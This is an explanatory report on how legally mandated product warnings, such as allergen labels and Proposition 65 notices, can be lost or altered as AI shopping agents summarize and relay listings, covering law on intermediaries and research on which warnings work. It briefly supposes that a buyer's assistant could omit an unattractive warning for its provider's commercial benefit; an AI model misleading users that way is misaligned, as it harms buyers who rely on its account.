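# Preserving mandated warnings through chains of AI intermediaries

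## What mandated warnings are and how AI agents come to relay them

A mandated warning is a statement that law or regulation requires someone to receive before or while they buy, sign or use something. Examples include allergen labels on food, choking-hazard notices on toys and the cancer warnings that California requires under its Proposition 65. The term also covers required disclosures, such as the total price of an order or the right to cancel it. People have usually seen these warnings on the packet, on the product page or above the signature line. Now they often get them through AI agents, which are programs that search, compare and sometimes buy on a person's behalf. An agent reads the business's text and passes on its own version, sometimes to another agent that does the same, and a warning can be lost or changed at any step.

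In a hypothetical example, a merchant's listing for a jar of almond butter ends with two sentences: "Contains: tree nuts. Made in a facility that also processes peanuts, milk and soy." The label is adapted from a sample listing in igrigorik's *feat* (2026), a change to a technical standard for shopping through AI agents. In the example, the law requires both sentences, although in practice statements about shared facilities are often voluntary. The buyer has a child with a severe milk allergy and has never mentioned the allergy to the assistant that does the shopping.

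1. A catalogue agent collects listings from many merchants and rewrites each one as a short, uniform record. For the jar it writes: "Stone-ground almond butter, unsweetened. Contains tree nuts; shared facility."
2. A shopping agent searches the catalogue for unsweetened spreads under $15, reads forty records and returns three. Its line on the jar is: "Almond butter, $12.99, unsweetened, good reviews, contains nuts."
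3. The buyer's personal assistant picks one of the three and writes: "I found an unsweetened almond butter with good reviews for $12.99. Shall I order it?"
4. The buyer says yes.

The first step removed the mention of milk by replacing three named allergens with "shared facility". The third step removed the mention of tree nuts, probably because it looked redundant next to the word "almond". A competent human editor might have made either cut to a product blurb. The assistant could not have restored the mention of milk, because it never saw the listing.

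A relay is any step in which an agent receives information and passes on its own version, and a chain is the whole sequence from merchant to buyer. Information about the jar goes through three relays.

Real catalogues already contain the first of them. Shopify, which hosts the online shops of millions of merchants, described in 2025 how its AI models shorten product titles ("iPhone 16 Pro 256GB Silver" becomes "iPhone 16"), summarize descriptions, and merge different merchants' listings of the same item into one record. The system was making about 40 million model calls a day. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot then read the catalogue, and they control the final ranking and wording. Shopify tells merchants that they cannot control exactly what an agent says. It also advises them to put the most important facts early, since some channels show only part of a description and may therefore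 omit a warning that comes last, as the almond butter's does.

This design shows where a warning could drop out, but not how often one does. Shopify also offers a separate data field that keeps regulatory warnings word for word, so the warnings at risk are those that a merchant has typed into the description instead.

### What the rules can fix besides the content

A rule may specify only what people must be told, but many also specify how or when. According to *AI shopping agents*, a summary by the law firm CMS, online retailers in the UK must give consumers the product's main characteristics and total price clearly and prominently, directly before they place an order. The order button must also make plain that pressing it creates an obligation to pay, for example by reading "Buy now". For the button, the rules come close to dictating the words.

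Wording matters more in some other regimes. Shopify's *Product disclosures*, the documentation for that separate data field, gives each warning a text to reproduce verbatim, a symbol where there is one, and a list of the places where it applies. The Proposition 65 cancer warning in its sample code consists of "WARNING", "Cancer" and a web address. An agent that paraphrased this as "may carry some health risks" would lose the required wording and most of the meaning. Rules can also cover placement. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*, an industry standard, not a law, requires shopping platforms to show an allergen notice close to the item it concerns.

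A warning's text usually doesn't include the rules about its timing, placement and prominence. An agent can therefore copy the two sentences of the almond butter warning perfectly without passing on when or where the buyer has to see them.

To judge whether a warning got through, it helps to split it into warning elements, meaning parts that someone can check separately. The usual ones are the hazard, who is affected, the condition, the consequence and the instruction. Here is the almond butter beside a choking warning modelled on one in Shopify's documentation:

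| Element | Almond butter | Toy with small parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Tree nuts as an ingredient; possible traces of peanuts, milk and soy | Small parts |
| Who is affected | Unstated (people with these allergies) | Children under 3 |
| Condition | The trace risk comes from a shared facility | None given |
| Consequence | Unstated (an allergic reaction) | Choking |
| Instruction | Unstated (avoid it if allergic) | Unsuitable for this age group |

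The food label is short because it relies on readers who already know what they are allergic to, so the names of the allergens are nearly the whole message. Of the four it lists, nuts are certainly in the jar and the other three might be. A check that tested only whether a summary mentions allergens would pass the catalogue agent's record, which had already lost three of the four.

Another risk is that an agent may fill in the gaps in the label. It might explain the first sentence by adding "Fine for anyone without a nut allergy," which seems helpful but is dangerous for the child with the milk allergy.

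### How agents read, shorten and hand over text

The agents in the example run on language models. A language model is software that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting one fragment, or token, at a time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such an agent as a language model combined with other software, such as tools, memory and ways to communicate, so that it can carry out tasks on its own. Tools let a shopping agent query a catalogue or fill a cart.

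A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Shopping fills the window quickly with, for example, forty product records, plus reviews, delivery terms, the buyer's messages and the model's own reasoning. The agent eventually reaches the limit, but its recall can worsen before then. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) cites studies in which models recalled information less accurately as the window filled up.

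A common remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the agent's working text with a short summary. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes agent software that does this by default once a session has used about 90% of its context window. *Automatic Context Compaction* (Navid, 2025) describes tools for developers using Anthropic's models that summarize the conversation so far with a single command.

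Compaction can create a chain inside a single agent. Suppose the shopping agent reads the merchant's full listing, including the allergens, then compacts its notes into a summary and works from that when choosing a product. If the summary omits the milk, the agent chooses without that information unless it rereads the listing, and the buyer doesn't see that this has happened.

Between agents, the equivalent moment is the handoff, when one agent gives text or data to the next. The receiving agent usually cannot see the sources behind what it is given. Reid and colleagues list information loss as one way that communication between agents fails. They were writing about the easier case, in which one organization controls every agent. In the almond butter's chain, the merchant, the catalogue, the shopping agent and the assistant could belong to four different companies. Chains also have no natural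 limit on length, because the Universal Commerce Protocol allows an agent to act for another agent, as well as for a person or an organization.

People cannot read millions of summaries, so companies often check them with an LLM judge, a language model that grades text. Shopify uses such judges to score generated titles and descriptions against detailed guidelines and to send weak ones to human reviewers. If the guidelines cover clarity and accuracy but not warnings, a judge could give full marks to "Stone-ground almond butter, unsweetened", which contains no warning.

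### Five ways to lose a warning

The chain above ended with a warning that was simply missing. It could have failed differently:

- Omitted: the assistant gives the price and the reviews and leaves out the allergens.
- Weakened: "Contains: tree nuts" becomes "may contain traces of nuts", for a jar that is mostly nuts.
- Detached from its product: the assistant recommends three spreads and adds at the end that "some of these involve nuts or milk".
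- Hidden: the full warning is there, inside a closed panel labelled "More details".
- Shown too late: the full warning arrives in the confirmation email, after the assistant has paid.

Some of these problems already occur on ordinary websites. Shopify's sample code for merchants puts regulatory warnings in a panel that is closed by default, so shoppers see the titles but must click to read the text. Agents add more places where something can go wrong and make it less likely that the person sees the original warning.

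The failures also require different checks. Comparing the assistant's message with the merchant's label would reveal the omission and the weakening, but not the problems with the closed panel or the email, where every word is intact.

### Three standards of success

"Did the warning survive?" is therefore too loose a question. Verbatim survival means that the warning arrives word for word. Survival of meaning means that every warning element arrives at its original strength, whatever the wording. Delivery means that the person sees the warning in time, in a form they can notice and understand. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another:

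| What reaches the buyer | Verbatim survival | Survival of meaning | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label's two sentences, beside the jar, before the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Made from almonds, in a factory that also handles peanuts, milk and soy", in the same place | No | Yes | Yes |
| The two sentences, in an email after payment | Yes | Yes | No |
| The two sentences, under a list of three spreads, with no sign of which one they concern | Yes | No | No |
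| "May contain traces of nuts", beside the jar, before the order | No | No | Only of the weaker version |

The second row is probably good enough for the child with the milk allergy. Whether it would satisfy a regulator depends on whether the rule fixes the wording, and a faithful paraphrase of a Proposition 65 notice or an order button may fall short. The fourth row shows that exact words do not guarantee the meaning, because the label refers to *this jar*, and readers of the packet knew that from the label's position.

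Verbatim survival is the easiest of the three to test, since a program can compare two strings of text. Testing survival of meaning requires a person or an LLM judge to assess each element. Delivery depends on what was on the screen and when, which a log of the messages between agents may not record. Companies might naturally measure verbatim survival and report it as if it were delivery.

### How much agents already shop for people

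People now commonly ask AI for shopping advice but still rarely let it pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23% trusted it to handle transactions. OpenAI's "Wallet", introduced in November 2026, already lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

AI shopping agents give uneven help. Wahba wrote that when the card company Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. The test didn't cover warnings, but agents that miss such questions may well also fail to ask about allergies.

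Retail traffic from AI tools is also growing fast but still small. On Cyber Monday 2026, AI tools sent US retail sites 91% more visits than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Yet Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that put AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic. Adobe counts people who clicked through to the merchant's own site, where they had a second chance to see the warning.

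Orders that an agent completes may offer no such second chance. Across the merchants that use Forter's services, the company's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many such orders during that holiday week as in the previous year's peak season. The multiple is so large mostly because there were few of these orders in 2025. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded only $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was around 0.05%.

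## Finding out which warnings must be passed on, and by whom

Anyone who wants to know whether warnings survived a chain of agents first needs a list of the warnings that had to survive it. For a single product, four steps produce one:

1. List every warning and disclosure attached to the item, wherever it sits: on the package, in the description, in a separate data field, in a leaflet or on the checkout page.
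2. Look up the rule behind each one and separate mandated text from voluntary text. Record the date of the rule too, because official lists of hazards change.
3. Note what the rule fixes: the content, the exact words, the place, the moment or the prominence.
4. Name who has to pass the warning on at each relay. If no law clearly binds anyone there, write that down.

Sorting mandated from voluntary text sounds like clerical work, but the almond butter shows how easily it goes wrong.

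### The almond butter under US food law

In the example, the law required both sentences of the merchant's warning, "Contains: tree nuts" and the statement about the shared facility. Actual US law requires neither in that form.

In the United States, a packaged food that contains one of nine major allergens (milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and sesame) must name it on the label. For tree nuts, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*FFDCA*) requires "the name of the specific type of nut". FDA, which enforces the Act, says in its guidance *Questions and Answers Regarding Food Allergens, Including the Food Allergen Labeling Requirements* (2025) that neither an ingredient list nor a "Contains" line may declare just "tree nuts", so the label on a jar of food containing almonds must name almonds.

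The manufacturer can name almonds in the ingredient list instead of using a "Contains" line. For a food with a single ingredient, the product's name is enough, so the words "almond butter" on a jar of plain ground almonds may already satisfy the law. If the manufacturer does use a "Contains" line, the line must name every major allergen in the ingredients.

The sentence about the shared facility is voluntary. The declaration rules don't cover allergens that get into a food by accident, which the FDA calls cross-contact, and the agency doesn't want them in the "Contains" line either. Food Safety Magazine explains that manufacturers print shared-facility statements anyway, largely because they fear liability. BakeryAndSnacks' *FDA allergen threshold guidance could reduce liability for food brands* (2026) reports that no formal requirements govern when or how to use them, and that the wording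 confuses consumers. Principles for precautionary allergen labels from ASFS (2025) add that practice differs along the supply chain. So a jar without such a statement may come from the same kind of factory as a jar with one.

| Text in the listing | Status in US law | What the rule fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Contains: tree nuts" | Naming the almonds is mandatory; a "Contains" line is one permitted way to do it | The name of the nut; if the manufacturer uses the line, also its first word, its completeness, its position and its type size |
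| "Made in a facility that also processes peanuts, milk and soy" | Voluntary | Only that it be truthful and not misleading |

The child in the example is allergic to milk, which appears only in the voluntary sentence. A chain of agents that passed on only the mandated warnings would lose the one statement this buyer needed. Legal status helps settle who is liable for a loss, but it is a poor basis for deciding which statements to pass on. The list should also include voluntary safety statements, marked as voluntary.

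Keeping the two sentences apart also prevents some plausible mistakes. An agent that merged them into "Contains almonds, peanuts, milk and soy" would present a possible trace as an ingredient. Adding "dairy-free" because milk isn't among the ingredients would be worse. The FDA expects a product with a "milk-free" claim to contain no milk allergen, even by accident, and tells manufacturers not to combine that claim with "may contain milk".

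Some makers declare allergens only in the ingredient list, so a program that copies only the "Contains" line will miss them. The FDA advises shoppers to read the whole list for the same reason. It also warns that names such as casein and whey, both milk proteins, may not reveal their source.

The date matters because the FDA removed coconut from its list of tree nuts in January 2025. "Contains" lines should therefore no longer mention coconut, though ingredient lists normally still must. The FDA expects older labels to stay on sale for a few years, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Accurate records of two similar coconut products can therefore differ, and an agent that compares only their "Contains" lines might wrongly tell someone with a coconut allergy that the product whose line omits coconut is safe.

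All of these duties apply to the package. The Act lets a manufacturer move the declaration off the label only if the government finds that the alternative protects public health. An FDA official quoted in DairyReporter's *FDA outlines allergen labeling dos, don'ts* (2025) said that a QR code or website cannot replace mandatory labelling. The jar should therefore arrive with the almonds named on it, whatever the three agents did, and the family can read the label before opening the lid. This safeguard comes after payment, and it covers the milk only if the manufacturer chose to print the second sentence. Loans and subscriptions have no package to carry a label, so if agents lose the disclosure of a fee or a cancellation right, the customer may not receive it another way.

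The US labelling statute doesn't expressly require an online listing to repeat the declaration, but European law does. Article 14 of the EU's food information regulation, Regulation 1169/2011, requires distance sellers to make nearly all mandatory information available before the purchase is concluded. Article 8 forbids food businesses to modify the information accompanying a food in a way that would mislead consumers or reduce their protection. The catalogue agent's edit therefore raises a legal question for a buyer in Dublin that it might not raise for one in Denver. The regulation, written in 2011, doesn't settle whether the operator of a software catalogue counts as a food business.

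### What the law asks of human intermediaries

For decades, courts and regulators have dealt with human intermediaries who fail to pass on warnings. Some of their solutions rely on the intermediary's judgment, while others require documentation.

For prescription drugs, American courts mostly trust the doctor to judge which warnings to pass on. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which takes its name from the 1966 appeals decision *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient, can weigh the risks and controls access to the drug. But under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, the manufacturer must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that no health-care provider will be in a position to reduce the risk. The classic case was mass vaccination,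 where nobody assesses each patient. Doctors have their own duties, chiefly to obtain informed consent, but these don't require them to repeat everything on the label.

*Physician Communication When Prescribing New Medications* (Tarn, Heritage and colleagues, 2006) examined what doctors told patients about new medicines, using audio recordings of 185 visits to 45 doctors in Sacramento, California, in 1999. The doctors prescribed 243 new medicines. They explained the purpose of 87% of them and named 74%, but they addressed adverse effects for only 35% and the length of treatment for 34%.

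These figures are old and come from two health systems. They also count only what was said during the visit, and a pharmacist or a leaflet may have filled some gaps. On the other hand, a doctor could meet the standard for "addressed" without mentioning the most serious risk.

Patients who aren't told about a medicine's side effects may believe it has none. Ho, Campos and Tarn (2021), in *Post-Visit Patient Understanding About Newly Prescribed Medications*, compared recordings of visits from 2009 and 2010 with surveys that 81 patients filled in straight afterwards. For 62 medicines the doctor had mentioned no side effects, and for 34 of those (55%) the patient reported that there were none. Patients reported the same for 11 of the 49 medicines (22%) whose side effects the doctor had mentioned. Some of those doctors had described a risk without calling it a side effect, or had called the drug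 "generally well tolerated". The comparison is observational, and patients could consult written information while answering, so it can't show that the doctor's silence alone caused the belief. It does suggest that omitting a warning can give people a false belief as well as leave them uninformed.

Training seems to help. In *Intervention to Enhance Communication About Newly Prescribed Medications* (2013), Tarn, Paterniti and colleagues tested a one-hour session for doctors built around five basic facts about a new medicine. According to UCLA Health's *Simple intervention helps doctors communicate better when prescribing medications*, they concluded that the session can improve what doctors tell patients, but that its clinical effect still needed testing.

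The doctrine is a poor model for shopping agents because its justification depends on an expert who knows the person at risk, and the assistant in the example doesn't know that the child exists. Even doctors often left out the risks. For some drugs with serious risks, US regulators require written information rather than relying on conversation. Under part 208 of the FDA's regulations, the manufacturer must supply a printed Medication Guide or the means to produce it, distributors must pass this on to pharmacies, and the pharmacy must give the guide to the patient or "the patient's agent". The drafters meant a human agent. Whether telling a software agent counts as telling its user is a separate question about delivery.

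Suppliers of industrial materials face a stricter test for when they may leave the warning to someone else. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court considered a case in which Special Electric had brokered crocidolite, an especially dangerous form of asbestos, to the pipe manufacturer Johns-Manville. William Webb handled the pipe at work and developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Special Electric argued that Johns-Manville was an expert buyer that already knew the danger.

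The court accepted that a supplier can discharge its duty to end users through an intermediary, on two conditions. The supplier must adequately warn the immediate buyer, or know that the buyer is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on that buyer to pass the warning on. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and how feasible it would be to warn users directly. Special Electric lost because the evidence didn't establish that it had relied on Johns-Manville in this way.

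An allergic reaction can kill, so if a court applied that reasoning to the almond butter merchant, a merchant who typed the allergens into the description would probably struggle to show that relying on the catalogue was reasonable, given Shopify's advice about shortened text and its separate field for warnings. *Webb* is only an analogy here, because it concerned the general duty to warn in injury cases. When a statute requires a particular business to make a disclosure, relying on someone else is usually no excuse.

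Regulators left less to judgment for dangerous chemicals at work. The US Hazard Communication Standard requires the manufacturer or importer to write a safety data sheet with 16 sections in a fixed order, and to send it with the first shipment to each customer and again with the first shipment after an update. Distributors must do the same for the businesses they supply. At the end of the chain, the employer must keep the sheets within workers' reach during every shift and train workers on the hazards. The employer may not remove or deface the label on an incoming container unless it immediately marks the container with the required information.

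The standard does let an employer put a shorter label on a container inside the workplace, with only general information about the hazard, provided that workers have immediate access to the rest. An AI catalogue could follow the same rule. Shortening the warning to "shared facility" would be tolerable if the next agent, and eventually the buyer, also received the full sentence, but in the example neither did.

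Under US food law, a written agreement can exempt a bulk container from most labelling while it is shipped to another company for further processing, but the FDA notes that no such exemption covers allergens. The receiving company needs to know what is in the container before it can label anything correctly.

California's Proposition 65 has the strongest requirements for proving that a warning arrived. Under its rules, a manufacturer or distributor can either put the warning on the product or send written notice to the next business or the retailer. The notice must identify the exact product, state that the product may expose people to a listed chemical, and include the warning materials, with wording for internet sales if the product is sold online. The sender must get electronic or written confirmation of receipt, and must renew both the notice and the confirmation every year. Retailers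 are then responsible for posting the warnings they receive. They are also liable if they cover, obscure or alter a warning label on the product.

In that system, the duty moves from one business to the next at an identifiable moment, and the sender holds evidence that it moved. Both features would suit chains of agents. But a confirmation proves only that the notice reached the retailer. Nobody has to confirm that shoppers saw the warning, and a retailer's agent could later leave it out of a summary. The technical equivalent, a receipt that software can check, has the same limit. From January 1, 2028, the short form of the warning must name at least one chemical, so the bare "Cancer" notice in Shopify's sample code will no longer be enough for newly made products.

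### Who is bound when the intermediary is software

No court or legislature treats an AI agent as a person who can owe a duty. The duty falls on whoever runs or supplies the agent, so the practical question is whose agent it is. A seller's agent, such as a chatbot on a merchant's website, acts for the merchant. A platform's agent, like the catalogue agent in the example, handles many merchants' goods for a company that doesn't sell them itself. A buyer's agent acts on the buyer's instructions.

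Sellers have the clearest duty. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 9, 2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Businesses must test and monitor their agents and make sure the agents don't mislead customers by what they say or leave out. The document is guidance, but the consumer law behind it is binding, and penalties can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

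An earlier Canadian case supports the same conclusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that and awarded damages, finding that the correct information on the linked page didn't excuse the chatbot's error. The tribunal handles small claims and doesn't set binding precedent, but its reasoning applies well to the almond butter example.

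It is less clear whether platforms must pass warnings on. In a CMA example, a deal-comparison service whose agent finds offers for customers should prominently disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. The example doesn't cover warnings about the products themselves. Still, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers businesses that promote other traders' products, so a platform whose agent changed "milk" to "shared facility" could plausibly face a claim for a misleading omission. No reported decision seems to have tested this. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, list mandatory disclosures among the areas where AI agents could cause breaches, and ask whether tests based on an "average consumer" will still work when software chooses.

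Chains also make it hard to find the company at fault. *The future of agentic AI*, from the UK's digital regulators (DRCF), warns that multi-agent systems may be even more opaque than single agents, which could lead businesses that deploy them to breach consumer law. If neither the catalogue nor the shopping agent keeps a copy of its input, nobody can show which of them dropped the milk warning.

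EU disclosure rules assume a human reader. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, points out that required buttons and prominent notices appear on screens, so agents that trade through software interfaces never encounter them. The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, argues in its *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* that sellers' duties to inform still apply when software makes the contract. It then proposed design requirements for digital assistants and rules on their suppliers' liability in its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, but these proposals are not law.

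The EU AI Act adds little on this point. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category called "agent" but covers agents as AI systems. For ordinary customer service or research agents, the main provision is Article 50, under which people should know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. A shopping assistant could comply with that article by saying it is an AI and still leave out an allergen warning. Under the Act as adopted, Article 50 was to apply from August 2026. Nannini and colleagues also found that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

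Starting January 1, 2027, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, will bar large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines from knowingly removing provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. This data records where a file came from and whether AI made or altered it. The ban doesn't mention product warnings, but it is a useful precedent because it places a duty on intermediaries that neither wrote the information nor sold anything.

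The remaining intermediary is the buyer's own agent, which the law covers least. The agent's provider is usually a business and the buyer is its customer, so general bans on misleading people apply to it. But it is far from obvious whether "I found an unsweetened almond butter with good reviews" is misleading because it doesn't mention milk, especially when the agent never received that information. And if a buyer runs a free model on a home computer, there may be no provider to hold responsible.

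The US bill that comes closest to addressing this problem is S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner released a draft in June 2026, saying that agents must be "accountable to the people they serve" (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, 2026), and formally introduced the bill on July 21. Large platforms would have to give access to registered agents acting for users. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, agents, and in effect their providers, would owe users duties like a trustee's: to follow instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, keep auditable records and act with ordinary prudence. The firm's account lists no duty to pass on a seller's warnings. A court might infer one from the duty to avoid foreseeable harm, since a prudent human shopper would probably mention allergens. But the bill doesn't allocate losses among consumers,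 sellers, platforms and providers when an agent makes a mistake. It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote, and no later action has surfaced.

Applied to the almond butter, the fourth step of the procedure gives an uneven result:

| Relay | Whose agent | UK | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogue agent | The platform's | Plausibly bound not to mislead by omission; untested for product warnings | General bans on deception; no specific duty to relay allergens |
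| Shopping agent | Its provider's, as a comparison service | As above, plus clear disclosure of coverage and ranking | As above |
| Personal assistant | The buyer's | The provider must not mislead its customer; a duty to relay is unclear | Unclear; S. 5051 would add general duties of care |

The merchant isn't in the table because it doesn't relay warnings, though it keeps its own duties to the buyer. The categories can also overlap. Busch sorts agents by whether they are inside a marketplace, independent of it, or built into a device's operating system. The assistant that a buyer thinks of as their own may come from a company that also sells products or takes money from merchants, and that company may have a commercial motive for leaving out an unattractive warning.

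Busch gives a reason to hesitate before legally requiring every agent to pass on every warning. Long lists of disclosures already overwhelm people, while an agent can read all of them and select what matters to its user. He suggests that disclosure rules might shift towards richer, machine-readable information, perhaps built into the protocols that agents use, with agents filtering it for each consumer. That could work better than any label for a buyer who has told the assistant about the milk allergy. In the example, the assistant doesn't know about the allergy, and the catalogue removed the word "milk" before any filter could act on it. Filtering near the buyer is defensible only if the agents upstream pass everything on, so the case for a strict duty to do so is strongest at the early relays, where current law addresses it least.

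Until legislators act, contracts can assign the duty. The Universal Commerce Protocol's rule on displaying allergen notices, for example, binds only the companies that adopt the standard. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover logging, incident notification and liability in their agreements with suppliers of agents. A merchant could add a clause on warnings, such as one requiring the catalogue to carry the two sentences unaltered and confirm their receipt. Where the law is unclear, the record for that relay should name the contract and the clause, or state that there is none.

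## Deciding what must survive: evidence on which warnings work

A single loan or medicine can carry dozens of warnings, and protecting each one takes engineering time. One way to set priorities is to ask, for each warning, who would choose differently without it and how much worse off they would be.

Most buyers of the almond butter would not be harmed if the listing omitted the word "milk". If researchers showed the listing to a thousand random shoppers and removed the word for half of them, they might find no difference in sales. But the word could keep the child with the milk allergy out of hospital. Most of the studies below report averages, so they understate the value of warnings that matter enormously to a few people.

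Some warnings are also useful even if they don't change what shoppers do. A manufacturer may reformulate a product to avoid printing a warning on it, and a customer may not need a cancellation notice until months after signing. A trial that measures only what people choose would miss both benefits.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The best-known critics of mandated disclosure are the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that it is among the most common and least useful forms of regulation. A disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right information, businesses present it well, and people notice it, read it, understand it and apply it to their own decision.

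Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the last part usually fails, and that people are often sensible not to read disclosures. A single disclosure may contain too much to absorb, and it competes with all the others a person meets. Lawmakers overlook this competition because they deal with one topic at a time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't expect simpler language to help much, since a complicated loan is still complicated when described in short words. They also think disclosure does harm when it lets lawmakers appear to have solved a problem and takes the place of stronger protection.

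Shoppers rarely open software licences when reading them is optional. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used browsing records from January 2007 to follow 45,091 US households on the websites of 66 software companies, all of which offered the licence as an optional page. Shoppers opened it in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software (0.05%), and in 40 of 28,007 visits to companies that gave it away (0.14%). The median reader of a retail licence left after 29 seconds, though the average retail licence had 2,277 words and would take at least eight minutes to read. The published version (2014) covered 90 companies and found one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

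These numbers also undermine a popular defence of fine print. Some economists and judges have argued that a minority of careful readers protects everyone else, because sellers who offer bad terms would lose those customers. The best-known model of this effect uses examples in which 20% to 30% of buyers are informed, roughly a hundred times the share Bakos and colleagues observed.

AI assistants could read the licences that people don't. An assistant can process a licence in seconds, and if a fifth of buyers used assistants that rejected unfair terms, sellers would have a reason to improve them. That requires the terms to reach the assistant, so a catalogue agent shouldn't delete a licence just because people never open it. But since people don't read licences, the assistant shouldn't paste 2,277 words into a chat window.

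The licence data are much weaker evidence about short warnings that people see without clicking, because someone who ignores a contract may still notice "Contains: almonds" on a jar.

### Warnings that changed what people chose

Defenders of mandated disclosure reply that many disclosures fail because they are long, abstract and badly timed, and that better ones do change decisions. Some of the strongest evidence for this comes from medicine.

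In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) describe a one-page table they designed to show how often each benefit and side effect occurs with and without a drug. Their example is Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors can add to an antidepressant. In the trials behind its approval for that use, an extra 11% of patients had a clinically important improvement and an extra 21% developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still. The drug's Medication Guide, the printed leaflet from the pharmacy, gives neither number and lists "inner sense of restlessness" among common complaints such as nausea and headache. Even if an AI agent copied the guide perfectly, the patient would have little idea of the risk.

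The two doctors and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested the box in two national randomized trials. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports that in one trial 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with the boxes, and 122 saw them with the standard small print. Among those who saw the boxes, 70% recognized that one drug was much more effective, compared with 8% of those who saw the small print. When asked to choose, 68% of the people with boxes picked the better drug, compared with 31% of the others. In the other trial, of drugs to prevent heart disease, 65% of the people without boxes overestimated one drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

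These gains are large, but it isn't clear what caused them. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most tests of such boxes compared them with material that had different content, so the benefit might come from the numbers, the table or both. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, a German guideline on health information found only two small trials and made no clear recommendation. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest as founders and shareholders of the company Informulary. If the benefit comes from the numbers alone, an AI assistant can safely turn the table into a sentence, but if the layout contributes, that rewrite loses part of the benefit.

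A later trial by Schwartz and Woloshin, with 2,944 participants, comes closer to measuring what readers lose when a summary omits a qualifying sentence. Some participants received brief explanations that lowering cholesterol isn't the same as preventing heart attacks, and that a new drug's safety is less certain than an old one's. With the first explanation, 71% chose a drug that had reduced heart attacks over one that had only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. When two drugs were equally effective, 53% chose the older one with the second explanation, compared with 34% without it. The choices were hypothetical, but 12 and 19 percentage points are large differences for a few sentences that an editor might cut.

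Experiments on real behaviour usually find smaller effects. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) worked with a national chain of payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. The law already required lenders to disclose the annual percentage rate (APR), usually well over 400%. The researchers printed extra information on the envelopes that 77 shops used to hand over the cash. Of 6,538 borrowers they approached, 1,441 agreed to take part.

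The envelope that added up the fees in dollars had the largest effect. It showed that borrowing $300 would cost $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. Over roughly the next four months, borrowers with ordinary envelopes took out a loan in 54% of their pay cycles. The dollar figures reduced this by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. Another envelope compared the APR with rates on familiar loans, and a third showed how long people usually take to repay. Their effects on whether people borrowed were smaller and less certain, but the study was too small to show that the dollar version was better than the other two. *Disclosure 2.5* (Credit Slips, 2013), which discusses the study, adds that only people who borrowed a small share of their income changed their behaviour. Those with relatively larger loans may have had no way out of the debt.

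Borrowers got the envelope after they had agreed to the loan, so it could influence only later borrowing. A late warning can therefore have some value when people make the same decision again, as they do with loans, subscriptions and groceries, but it would not help a child who has already eaten the almond butter.

Cigarette warnings also reach people repeatedly. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina to packs with pictorial warnings on the front and back or packs with text-only warnings. Over four weeks, 40% of the pictorial group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text-only group. By the end, 5.7% of the pictorial group and 3.8% of the text-only group had gone at least seven days without smoking.

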